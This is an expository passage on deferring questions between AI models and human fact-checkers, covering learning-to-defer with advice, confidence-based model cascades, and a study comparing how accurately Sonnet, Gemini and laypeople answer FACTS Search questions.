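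Helping the checker can take resources too. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) treats choosing an expert and choosing what advice to give them as one decision, with a penalty for each. An expert who would be the worse choice without advice can become the better one if the advice improves their answers by more than its penalty. In the fact-checking study, laypeople with quotations rated about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 for laypeople without help in the first round. The quotations were worth the extra time at first, but not once practised raters did as well without them.

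Automated checks are much cheaper and quick. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes systems that try a cheap model first and pass the question to a more expensive one if a scoring program scores the answer too low, or if several cheap models disagree. It proposes a version in which the model monitors its own token probabilities and can stop partway through an answer that is going badly. How much this helps depends on how well the model predicts its own chance of success.

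Using a better model can also make human checking unnecessary. In the study by Shi and colleagues, routing FACTS Search questions between Sonnet and people raised accuracy from 81% to as much as 86%. Gemini alone scored 89%, and adding people made almost no difference.

A second model is a weaker safeguard when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Shi and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that Gemini was right on about 24% of the test items that Sonnet got wrong, while people without AI help were right on about 37%, even though they were slightly less accurate than Gemini overall. People could therefore correct more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini could, if a program could tell when to believe them. This matters most for the most capable model available, because no stronger model exists to check its doubtful answers.
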